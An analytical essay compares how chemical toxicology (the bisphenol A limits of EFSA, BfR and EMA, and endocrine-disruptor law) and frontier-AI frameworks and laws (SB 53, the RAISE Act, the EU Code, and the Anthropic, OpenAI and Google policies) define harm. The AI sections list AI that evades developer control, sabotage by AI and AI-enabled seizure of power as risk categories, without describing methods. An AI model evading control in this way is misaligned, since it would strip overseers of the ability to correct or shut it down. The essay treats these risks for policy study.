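Suppose a chemical in lunchboxes damages rats' kidneys, and the reference point for this effect is 20,000 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram a day. At much lower doses, the chemical makes rats prefer saltier water but leaves them otherwise healthy, and the reference point for that effect is 20 micrograms. The table shows the possible limits, in micrograms per kilogram a day.

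| Critical effect | Factors of 10 × 10 | Factors of 10 × 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney damage | 200 | 20 |
| Taste for salt | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A committee that distrusts the evidence and adds another factor of 10 lowers the limit tenfold. A committee that counts the taste for salt as an adverse effect lowers it a thousandfold. (The example is less far-fetched than it sounds. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, list a change in salt preference among the likely effects of bisphenol A on adult animals.)

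The benchmark response usually has a smaller influence, but not a negligible one. Perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient that can get into drinking water, reduces the thyroid gland's uptake of iodide. *Development of a Health-Protective Drinking Water Level for Perchlorate* found it was not obvious how large a reduction was adverse, so it calculated doses for three. A reduction of 14% corresponded to 0.0188 milligrams per kilogram a day, 10% to 0.013 and 5% to 0.0068. The paper chose 5%, which gave a dose almost two-thirds lower than 14% would have.

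By contrast, EFSA chose a looser benchmark than its default for 3-MCPD, a contaminant that forms when manufacturers refine vegetable oils. According to *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol*, EFSA's panel used a 23% fall in rats' sperm counts instead of the default 5%, because male rats can still father young after losing 90% of their sperm reserves.

Some toxicologists would replace such judgements with a statistical rule. One proposal treats an effect as critical when it reaches an eighth of the largest possible effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rule would make assessments more consistent, but *Benchmark Response Values for Error‐Corrected Sequencing Mutagenicity Assessment Technologies* concedes that nobody can yet judge objectively whether small effects are adverse.

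The uncertainty factors, by contrast, raise questions of fact. If two toxicologists disagree about whether people are three or ten times as sensitive to a chemical as rats, a study of how both species process it could settle the disagreement. A study might also show that a taste for salt leads to high blood pressure, but it could not show that the taste is a harm in itself.

### What counts as an adverse effect?

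The World Health Organization (WHO) defines an adverse effect as a change in an organism, system or population that impairs its ability to function or to cope with additional stress, or increases its susceptibility to other influences. The change may be in form, physiology, growth, development, reproduction or lifespan. EU officials use this definition, given in full in *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*, when they assess chemicals that interfere with hormones.

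Deciding what counts as "impairment" takes judgement because the word implies a standard of how well something ought to work. A male rat that has lost half its sperm may father as many pups as before, so in one sense its ability to function is intact. But it has less in reserve if it falls ill, and the WHO definition also covers a reduced ability to cope with stress. A person with the same loss might be closer to infertility. An assessor has to decide whether losing a reserve that the animal may never need is a harm.

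The body's adaptations to a chemical can also be hard to classify as harmful or harmless. For example, a liver may produce more enzymes to break down a chemical. Hardy and colleagues call a response adaptive if the organism survives without any impairment of function, but they warn that some adaptations can eventually become adverse. Whether an effect counts as harm can also depend on whether the concern is for individual animals or the population. Many fish lay far more eggs than could ever grow into adults, so a chemical that reduces the number of eggs may affect each fish without reducing the population.

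Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the WHO definition is "very broad". EFSA narrows it to biologically relevant effects, which are those that experts consider "important and meaningful" for health. Importance depends partly on values, but most of the experts' decisions are uncontroversial because effects such as tumours and birth defects are obviously bad.

Other definitions cover different effects. *Evaluating adverse effects of environmental agents in food* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency's definition, which includes a biochemical change if it affects the performance of the whole organism or its ability to respond to a further challenge. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* quotes a narrower definition from Nohynek and colleagues, who equate an adverse health effect with toxicity, meaning disease or functional impairment. A change in the number of immune cells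 in an animal that seems healthy could count as adverse under the WHO's definition but not under theirs.

### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make a hard, clear plastic and the resins that line food cans. Small amounts can pass into food. High doses of BPA harm reproduction in animals, and assessors have argued for decades about low doses. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) compares the limits that European authorities have proposed since 2006. The table gives them in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight a day.

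| Year | Authority | Critical effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | Lower body and organ weights in rodents | 50,000 |
| 2015 | EFSA (temporary) | Change in kidney weight in mice | 4,000 |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 0.04 |
| 2023 | EFSA | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 0.2 |
| 2023 | German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) | Lower sperm count in rats | 200 |

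The immune cells are Th17 cells, which help fight fungal infections but also contribute to inflammation. In the experiment that EFSA used, pregnant mice drank water containing BPA, and researchers counted the Th17 cells in their offspring's spleens. In female offspring, these cells rose from about 1.2% of the cells counted to about 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

EFSA set the benchmark response at a 40% increase, which would take a mouse from 1.2% to about 1.7%. The reference point was 530 nanograms per kilogram a day. EFSA multiplied this by 0.0155 to allow for how differently mice and people process BPA, which gave a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms. It then divided by 50: 2.5 for other differences between mice and people, 10 for differences between people, and 2 for remaining doubts about the evidence. The result was 0.164 nanograms, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

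The 2015 calculation began with a 10% change in kidney weight and a mouse dose of 8,960,000 nanograms. Converting this to a human dose gave 609,000 nanograms, which EFSA divided by 150 to reach a limit of about 4,000. The uncertainty factors were smaller in 2023, which by itself would have tripled the limit. The limit instead fell 20,000-fold because the new conversion from mice to people lowered it about fourfold and the new critical effect lowered it about 17,000-fold.

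BfR rejected the result. It reviewed more than 600 studies from 20 years and based its own limit on sperm counts, with a reference point of 26,000 nanograms in rats, about 49 times EFSA's figure for mice. The two limits differ a thousandfold, so another factor of about 20 must come from how each authority converted animal doses to human ones. This fits BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products*, which criticises EFSA's conversion for relying on measurements from one or two mice over a single hour. BfR thinks this alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

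This part of the gap is purely about uncertainty. Both authorities want to know how much BPA reaches a person's blood, and they could find out with better measurements.

The rest of the gap doesn't depend only on the immune cells either. Lambré and colleagues report that BPA also affected egg follicles in the ovaries, sperm movement and uric acid levels, with reference points at most seven times higher than the one for immune cells. If EFSA had ignored the immune cells and kept everything else the same, its limit would have been at most about 1.4 nanograms, and the German limit would still have been more than 140 times higher.

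### Does the cell change predict disease, or is it a harm?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, also objected. BPA can get into medicines from their packaging, including the bags used for intravenous feeding. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that the number of Th17 cells had risen in mice but denied that anyone had shown that this causes disease. The report concludes that the agencies could not agree, partly because they "rely on different definitions of adversity".

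EFSA and EMA argue mostly about prediction, although their disagreement sounds like ambiguity. Toxicologists distinguish an intermediate endpoint, such as a change in cells, from an apical endpoint, such as asthma or infertility. The definition of adversity that EFSA uses doesn't require an apical endpoint, but EFSA agrees with EMA that assessors should use an intermediate endpoint only if it has a causal link to an apical one. Neither agency claims that a small increase in Th17 cells would matter if it never made anybody ill.

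The swap test, which exchanges the two agencies' beliefs, supports the same conclusion. EFSA's own rule would require it to disregard the extra cells if it became certain that they cause no disease, and EMA would have no reason left to ignore them if it became certain that they cause asthma.

EMA wants direct evidence that the change in Th17 cells is a step on the path to disease. EFSA accepts that many weaker pieces of evidence can together establish a link, and it asked experts to estimate how probable that link is. EFSA notes that Th17 cells are involved in psoriasis and some kinds of asthma. BfR replies that the cells may accompany such diseases without causing them, and that drugs targeting the cells have failed to treat several of these diseases.

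A large American study on rats adds to the doubts. Researchers gave rats up to 25 million nanograms of BPA per kilogram a day, from the womb until the age of two. They looked for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harmful ones. EFSA replies that the study did not examine Th17 cells in mice. That is true, but if a finding in mice may not apply to rats, it may not apply to people either, which weakens the case for harm in humans.

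The mice in the experiment lived in cages made from BPA-based plastic, so they may have received more than the intended dose. Leist and colleagues add that the raw data are unavailable, that the animals' feed may have contained soy compounds that act like the hormone oestrogen, and that nobody has independently confirmed the result. EFSA cites more recent studies that found effects on Th17 cells at similar doses. Leist and colleagues want agencies to have the power to commission a new experiment when results conflict so sharply. That would be a sensible use of money here, because so much of the dispute is about facts.

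Some ambiguity remains, because EFSA associates the loss of ovarian follicles with fertility ending early, while EMA sees no proof of impaired fertility. Even if they agreed on how many follicles a woman would lose, they might disagree about whether the loss harmed her if she never wanted more children. BfR is closer to EFSA here than its criticism suggests, because it accepts a reduced sperm count in rats as a basis for a limit even if the rats are still fertile. The 40% benchmark is also a judgement about when a change starts to matter.

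Someone outside the agencies could argue that companies wrong people simply by altering their immune systems without consent. On that view, the cell change is a harm whether or not it leads to disease, and the rat study is irrelevant. The agencies' published arguments do not include this view, so most of the gap between their limits is due to uncertainty, though nobody can give an exact share.

How much proof each agency requires also involves a value judgement, and their different jobs may help explain why they differ. EFSA sets a level that should be safe for everyone over a lifetime. EMA has to weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits, and patients who need a feeding bag could suffer if EMA reacted to a false alarm about it.

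EFSA only gives advice. The European Commission and member states decide how much of a chemical may pass from packaging into food, as BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) explains. In December 2024 the Commission adopted Regulation 2024/3190, which bans BPA from materials that touch food, with a few exceptions such as certain filter membranes. Most manufacturers had until July 2026 to comply, but makers of cans for fish, fruit and vegetables have until January 2028.

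Although the two limits differ a thousandfold, the choice between them mattered less for the ban than one might expect. Using data from 2008 to 2012, BfR estimates that adults took in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, not counting till receipts. Everyone in that range was over EFSA's limit, and many people may have been over the German one. But intake has since fallen, and BfR wanted new measurements before anyone drew conclusions.

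### Endocrine disruptors

BPA is also an endocrine disruptor, a chemical that causes harm by interfering with hormones. Whether the definition should require harm was disputed. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* contrasts a definition from a 1996 European workshop, which requires adverse health effects, with one from a 1995 American workshop, which does not mention them. A chemical that blocks a hormone without making any animal ill is an endocrine disruptor only under the American definition.

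The choice of definition has large consequences because EU law generally bars these chemicals from pesticides unless people's exposure is negligible, without first requiring a tolerable daily intake. The definition therefore largely determines which chemicals are restricted, whereas elsewhere that depends more on a calculation. The Commission considered several options, including a separate class for chemicals that act on hormones but have no evidence of harm. Another option would have taken potency into account, so a chemical that disrupts hormones only at high doses might have avoided the ban.

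A 2012 EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the European Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden took it to court. The Commission argued that it first needed to study the criteria's economic and other impacts. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The 2012 law did not require an impact assessment, and the court held that the Commission must define the criteria objectively from scientific data, independently of all other considerations, especially economic ones.

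The court had good reason to keep the cost to industry out of the definition. Whether a chemical disrupts hormones doesn't depend on how much money it makes, and the legislature had already balanced health against trade when it wrote the law. But the ruling could not remove every value judgement, because the criteria that followed in 2017 and 2018 require an adverse effect. They also require that the chemical act on hormones and that this action plausibly cause the effect. The officials' guidance calls the definition of adversity generic and leaves assessors to follow existing practice, which *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* criticises as not transparent.

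The dispute over some pesticides that kill pests by disrupting their hormones showed how little "scientific" criteria can settle. The Commission's first draft of the pesticide criteria exempted these products, and the European Parliament blocked the draft in October 2017 on the grounds that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Nobody doubted that the products disrupted insects' hormones, and farmers used them for that purpose. The disagreement was partly about whether a chemical designed to do this should get special treatment when it might also affect other species.

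REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, covers endocrine disruptors in a different way. Officials can list a chemical as a "substance of very high concern", and companies may then need permission to use it. Some types of chemical qualify as a class, including those that cause cancer or damage fertility. Others, such as endocrine disruptors, can qualify case by case under Article 57(f) if there is scientific evidence of "probable serious effects" that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern".

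In the threshold formula, "probable" corresponds to p and "serious" to v. "Equivalent" requires a comparison between harms, such as a hormonal effect on a child's development and a cancer in old age. Officials have considered whether an effect is irreversible, how long it takes to appear, how it changes quality of life and whether anyone can establish a safe dose. Only some of these are toxicological questions. The test is useful because officials have to argue for the comparison instead of hiding it in a definition.

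BPA was added to the list in 2017 for both its reproductive toxicity and its effects on hormones. Industry challenged the listing, and BeverageDaily reports that the EU's Court of Justice upheld it.

### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Some philosophers object that facts and values cannot be separated even this far. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

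Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists also face this risk well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. In 1978 scientists at Dow Chemical reported the results of feeding dioxin to rats for two years, after pathologists had examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel did so in 1990 for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin.

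Among 50 female rats on the middle dose, the original team found liver tumours or similar growths in 18, the agency's pathologist in 27 and the industry's panel in 9. The counts differed partly because pathologists had changed their rules for classifying such growths by 1990, but some slides were also borderline. Calling a doubtful growth a tumour may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless costs, while calling it harmless may leave people unprotected. Douglas concluded that pathologists have to use values to weigh these errors against each other.

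Her argument shows that a probability can have values built into it, so an analyst should ask how each side arrived at its figures. But disputes about probability still differ from disputes about harm. The people who read the dioxin slides could all agree that liver cancer is terrible and still disagree about a slide. If they classified the same slides by the same written rules, without knowing which rats had received dioxin, their totals would probably move closer together. That exercise would not help people agree on whether a taste for salt is a harm.

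The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so no single verdict of "safe" suits both, though they can use the same probability.

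Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This is not quite convincing, since people can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Douglas's example of the slides is a better answer. A pathologist could write "60% likely to be a tumour" on each slide, but earlier choices, such as which strain of rat to use and which growths to examine, also affect the result. Nobody can attach a probability to every such choice, but scientists can still follow Jeffrey's advice for the few that matter most.

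EFSA tried something close to this with BPA. Its experts estimated the probability that some adverse effect would have a benchmark dose below the 8.2 nanograms it had calculated for immune cells. Their average was between 57% and 73%. EFSA published those figures, then applied the uncertainty factor of 2 to reach a dose that was equally likely to be too high or too low. A panel that wanted to be 95% sure the dose was not too high would have chosen a larger factor, and toxicology does not establish that 50% is the right level of assurance.

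The experts also had to judge whether each effect was "relevant and adverse for humans", and they differed substantially over the effects on immune cells and allergic lung inflammation. An expert could give a low probability either because they doubted that the cell change happens in people or because they were sure it happens but thought it harmless. The average alone doesn't show which reason an expert had. EFSA could have distinguished the two by asking first how likely each change was to occur in people, and then whether it would be harmful if it did.

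## Which outcomes do current AI frameworks and laws count as harm?

Most frameworks and laws for frontier AI count mass death and very large financial losses as harm if they result from weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. They differ on how many deaths they require, what to compare a new model with, and whether damage to people's rights or to democracy also counts.

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI sets out its own definitions in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in version 2, and the definitions it uses to comply with the law in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*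 (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it still used that framework to classify its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. The laws resemble the companies' documents partly because they built on the early company frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

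| | Kinds of outcome | Severity floor | Baseline | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, policy 3.4** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, research so fast that it upsets global security | No number; "the most severe potential harms" | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Lesser harms, which other policies cover |
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021; for self-improvement, researchers' output in 2024 | Persuasion; slow harms that can be remedied |
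| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework** | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | For biological and chemical help, tools of 2021 | None listed |
| **Google, framework 3.1** | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI | "Significant" and "severe", without numbers | For misuse, a world without generative AI; other public models also count | Lesser harms, which other policies cover |
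| **California and New York** | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI, AI that evades control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Information available without foundation models | Lawful acts of the federal government |
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | No number; "significant impact" on the EU market | None fixed | Risks not specific to the most capable models |

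### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

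California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the cause of the deaths as well as their number. Suppose several hospitals rely on a model that miscalculates drug doses, and 200 patients die in a day. That is four times the law's minimum number of deaths, but the risk of such an accident would probably not count as catastrophic because the error doesn't involve a weapon, a crime or a model escaping control.

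The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helps 1,000 fraudsters steal $2 million each, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the floor. The word "property" may also exclude lost trade. A cyberattack that closes a country's ports for a month could cost many billions in trade without damaging any equipment, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as lost property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "economic damage", which clearly includes lost trade.

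Counting serious injuries makes a large difference for some weapons. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. The deaths alone would fall far short of California's floor, but the deaths and severe injuries together would probably exceed it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities" when it describes the floor, although elsewhere it adopts California's definition in full.

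Each floor also implies a rough exchange rate between lives and money. In California, 50 deaths and $1 billion have the same legal effect, so one death corresponds to $20 million. If "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, one death corresponds to $100 million. The drafters probably just picked round numbers, but on that reading OpenAI's floor is 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times for money, which raises the bar more for a purely financial disaster than for a deadly one.

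New York's legislature originally set a floor of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act largely adopts California's definition, including the floor of 50. An attack that would seriously injure 70 people now meets New York's floor, but would not have under the first version. The main purpose of the change was to give companies similar rules in both states. It did not reflect new evidence about such attacks or a new judgment about how bad 70 injuries are.

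### One company, two floors

OpenAI applies both of its floors to many of the same models. Suppose its staff estimate that, in the coming year, a new model has a 5% chance of leading to a cyberattack that poisons a city's water and kills 80 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an epidemic that kills 20,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 80 = 4 from the cyberattack and 0.0001 × 20,000 = 2 from the epidemic.

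Both disasters exceed the Frontier Governance Framework's floor of 50 deaths, so the total there is 6 expected deaths. Only the epidemic reaches the thousands of deaths that the Preparedness Framework requires, so the total there is 2. Under a hypothetical company limit of 5 expected deaths, the model would fail under the first framework and pass under the second, even though the probabilities are the same.

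The two floors also suggest different priorities. A new filter that halved the chance of the cyberattack would lower the first total from 6 to 4, a larger reduction than halving the epidemic risk would bring. It would not change the second total, because the threshold formula sets v to 0 for every outcome below the severity floor, however likely the outcome is.

The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI's other safety measures cover many harms below its severity threshold, and that OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Governance Framework says that the older Preparedness Framework may use different definitions because OpenAI also intends it to advance the science of managing severe risks and to include practices that go beyond the law.

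In practice, the two floors have had less effect than the example suggests, because OpenAI mostly uses the same capability thresholds in both documents. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches both when it gives novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. The third tier for cyberattacks likewise matches the "Critical" threshold.

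This is odd if capability thresholds are supposed to come from risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. With a lower floor, smaller attacks count too, and a model may need less ability to help with a small attack than with a large one, so a 40-fold drop in the floor would normally change the capability threshold. Perhaps the original threshold was already low enough, since a known chemical weapon in a novice's hands might well kill dozens of people but not thousands. Or OpenAI may have kept a familiar threshold and changed the definition of harm. The published wording fits both explanations.

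The documents differ more in which outcomes they list. The Frontier Governance Framework includes manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Preparedness Framework treats only as a subject for research.

### "Catastrophic", "severe" and "significant"

Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which a footnote describes as the risk of the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses specific legal thresholds, such as those in SB 53, in separate documents because it wants the policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important rather than cover every legal duty.

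The policy is more specific about scale in one threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is 300,000 times California's floor for deaths. Anthropic's separate threshold for known weapons requires only a "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

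A plain-meaning definition lets Anthropic's staff treat the collapse of a government as catastrophic without estimating how many people would die. But two of them could disagree about whether an attack that killed 3,000 people was catastrophic, and the footnote would not help them decide.

Google describes harm as either "severe" or "significant", where Anthropic uses one word. Google's "Critical Capability Levels" mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, and its "Tracked Capability Levels", added in April 2026, mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A model needs a safety case if it reaches a critical level, but not if it reaches only a tracked level. Google gives no number for either word, so an outsider cannot tell whether an attack that killed 60 people would count as significant or severe.

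These lists also include outcomes other than deaths or losses. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Whether such a shift is a harm depends largely on whom one asks. People in the country that gained power might welcome it and people in the country that lost power would not, even if both groups had predicted it with the same confidence.

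OpenAI tracks AI's ability to improve itself because this could make new dangers appear faster than the company could find and control them. Google tracks automated AI research because it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Like the extra immune cells in the dispute over bisphenol A, faster research is listed mainly because of what it might lead to. If OpenAI were certain that it could always control new dangers in time, it would have little reason to worry about the speed.

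Loss of control is harder to classify. Under SB 53, a model's escape from its developer counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the risk more broadly, as stemming from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People who agree on the probability of every event could still disagree about whether a loss of control is harmful. If humans could no longer switch off a system that ran their economy, some people would consider that a harm in itself, even if the system ran the economy well, while others would object only if the system did something bad.

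### The EU's five types of risk

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

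The Code of Practice turns the five kinds of harm in this definition into five types of risk. It adds many examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to public mental health, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. It also mentions non-human welfare and the concentration of power.

Few other documents in this field would cover animal welfare or concentration of power. Suppose farmers use a model to design barns that hold twice as many chickens at lower cost, and the chickens suffer for it. No person is hurt and farm incomes rise, so the outcome doesn't count as harm under California's AI law or OpenAI's frameworks. A company that follows the Code should at least consider whether to include it in its list of risks. Concentration of power would cover, for example, a small group that used AI to replace the officials and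 soldiers who might otherwise refuse its orders, and so might take over a country without killing 50 people.

Companies that sign the Code do not have to treat all these examples as systemic risks. They compile a list of risks that could arise from their model, drawing on the five types, and then decide which are systemic. But they must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
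- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

So far the longer list has had little visible effect on the companies' published categories. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the Code, and the framework covers exactly the four specified risks. Google's four areas are close to those risks. Both companies may have considered privacy, animals and the concentration of power and concluded that their models posed no systemic risk in these areas, but their frameworks do not give reasons for such a conclusion.

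### The dispute over fundamental rights

The short list was controversial while independent experts were drafting the Code for the European Commission. Their first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only the four risks now in the final version. The drafters moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second, optional list.

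Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested to the Commission. The Act explicitly names fundamental rights, and they argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. Civil-society groups also objected, and Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting.

A legal argument for the shorter list is that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Suppose thousands of employers use a chatbot to screen job applications, and it rejects older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. This could be unjust to many people, but a much simpler program could do the same, and employers discriminated before they had computers. Other parts of the AI Act already set rules for AI systems used in hiring, and Europe has separate laws against discrimination.

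Critics of the shorter list could reply that the scale is new. If one model screens applicants for half the employers in a country, its bias could shut a person out of jobs at all of them, whereas a biased manager affects only one firm. Employers are also more likely to hand such decisions to a very capable model than to a simple one.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could measure whether better models discriminate less, and how many employers rely on the same one. If discrimination were unrelated to a model's capabilities, a critic who accepted the Act's definition would have to accept that it was not a systemic risk, but might still think it a grave harm that the EU ought to regulate in some other way. Because the label "systemic" combines how bad something is with where it comes from, people who argued about the label were sometimes arguing about different things.

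The final Code, published in July 2025, compromised on fundamental rights. Signatories must consider risks to these rights as one of five types of risk when identifying systemic risks, but they are not among the four risks that signatories must always assess. A company can therefore consider discrimination, decide that it is not a systemic risk from its model, and assess it no further.

### What to compare a model with

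People who agree on which harms count and how severe they must be still have to decide how much of the danger to attribute to a particular model. Terrorists could find information about pathogens before chatbots existed, so developers usually count only the danger a model adds.

Which outcomes a framework counts as harm depends on the baseline it compares them with. OpenAI compares the biological and chemical help a model gives a novice with the help the novice could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. But it measures AI's effect on OpenAI's research against what the company's researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, as the team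 would have had to do with only the best AI models of 2023.

Google defines its misuse thresholds against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, Google uses a moving baseline, since it also considers what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

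Whether a model's ability counts as added risk can depend on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, and a 2% chance with the best AI models of 2023. Company A then releases a model that raises the chance to 5%. A month later, Company B finishes a model that does the same. B's model adds 4 percentage points to the 2021 baseline and 3 to the 2023 baseline, but nothing to what is already on the market. If B had released its model before A, the whole increase from 2% to 5% would have been attributed to B's model.

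Once both models are on the market, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, because attackers would use the other. But if both companies withdrew their models, a novice's chance would fall from 5% back to 2%. An assessor who looks at one company at a time will therefore attribute the 3-point increase to neither.

There is still a good argument for a moving baseline. If B keeps its model off the market while A's remains available, the public is no safer, and B's customers lose any benefit from it. This argument depends on facts that evidence could settle, such as whether attackers would switch to A's model and whether A might soon improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. But people who agree on all the percentages can still disagree about whether B is responsible for everything its product does or only for the difference it makes. The dispute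 over whether to compare Bt maize with a sprayed or an unsprayed field had the same form.

OpenAI limits its use of this argument. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from being the least careful company, but standards could still fall, because OpenAI could keep lowering its safeguards as long as they stayed slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once a competitor has raised that risk.

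SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats a textbook, but not that it only repeats a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion could still widen if someone posts a chatbot's instructions on an ordinary website. A later developer might then claim that the website is the source, and a court would have to decide whether it was.

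### Anthropic's case for looking at the whole industry

Anthropic changed its approach to other companies' risks in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

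In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

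It therefore separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate most AI research should make a strong argument that no user, however well funded, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It hopes to meet some of these recommendations alone but does not promise to follow all of them unless others do. It promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

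The argument is partly a prediction, which people can dispute. A pause might persuade other companies or governments to slow down too, in which case the careful company would do more than give up its place. Anthropic, like any developer in its position, also has an obvious interest in concluding that the world is better off if it continues. If every company considers itself the careful one, they can all use the argument at once, and the total risk they all object to will keep rising.

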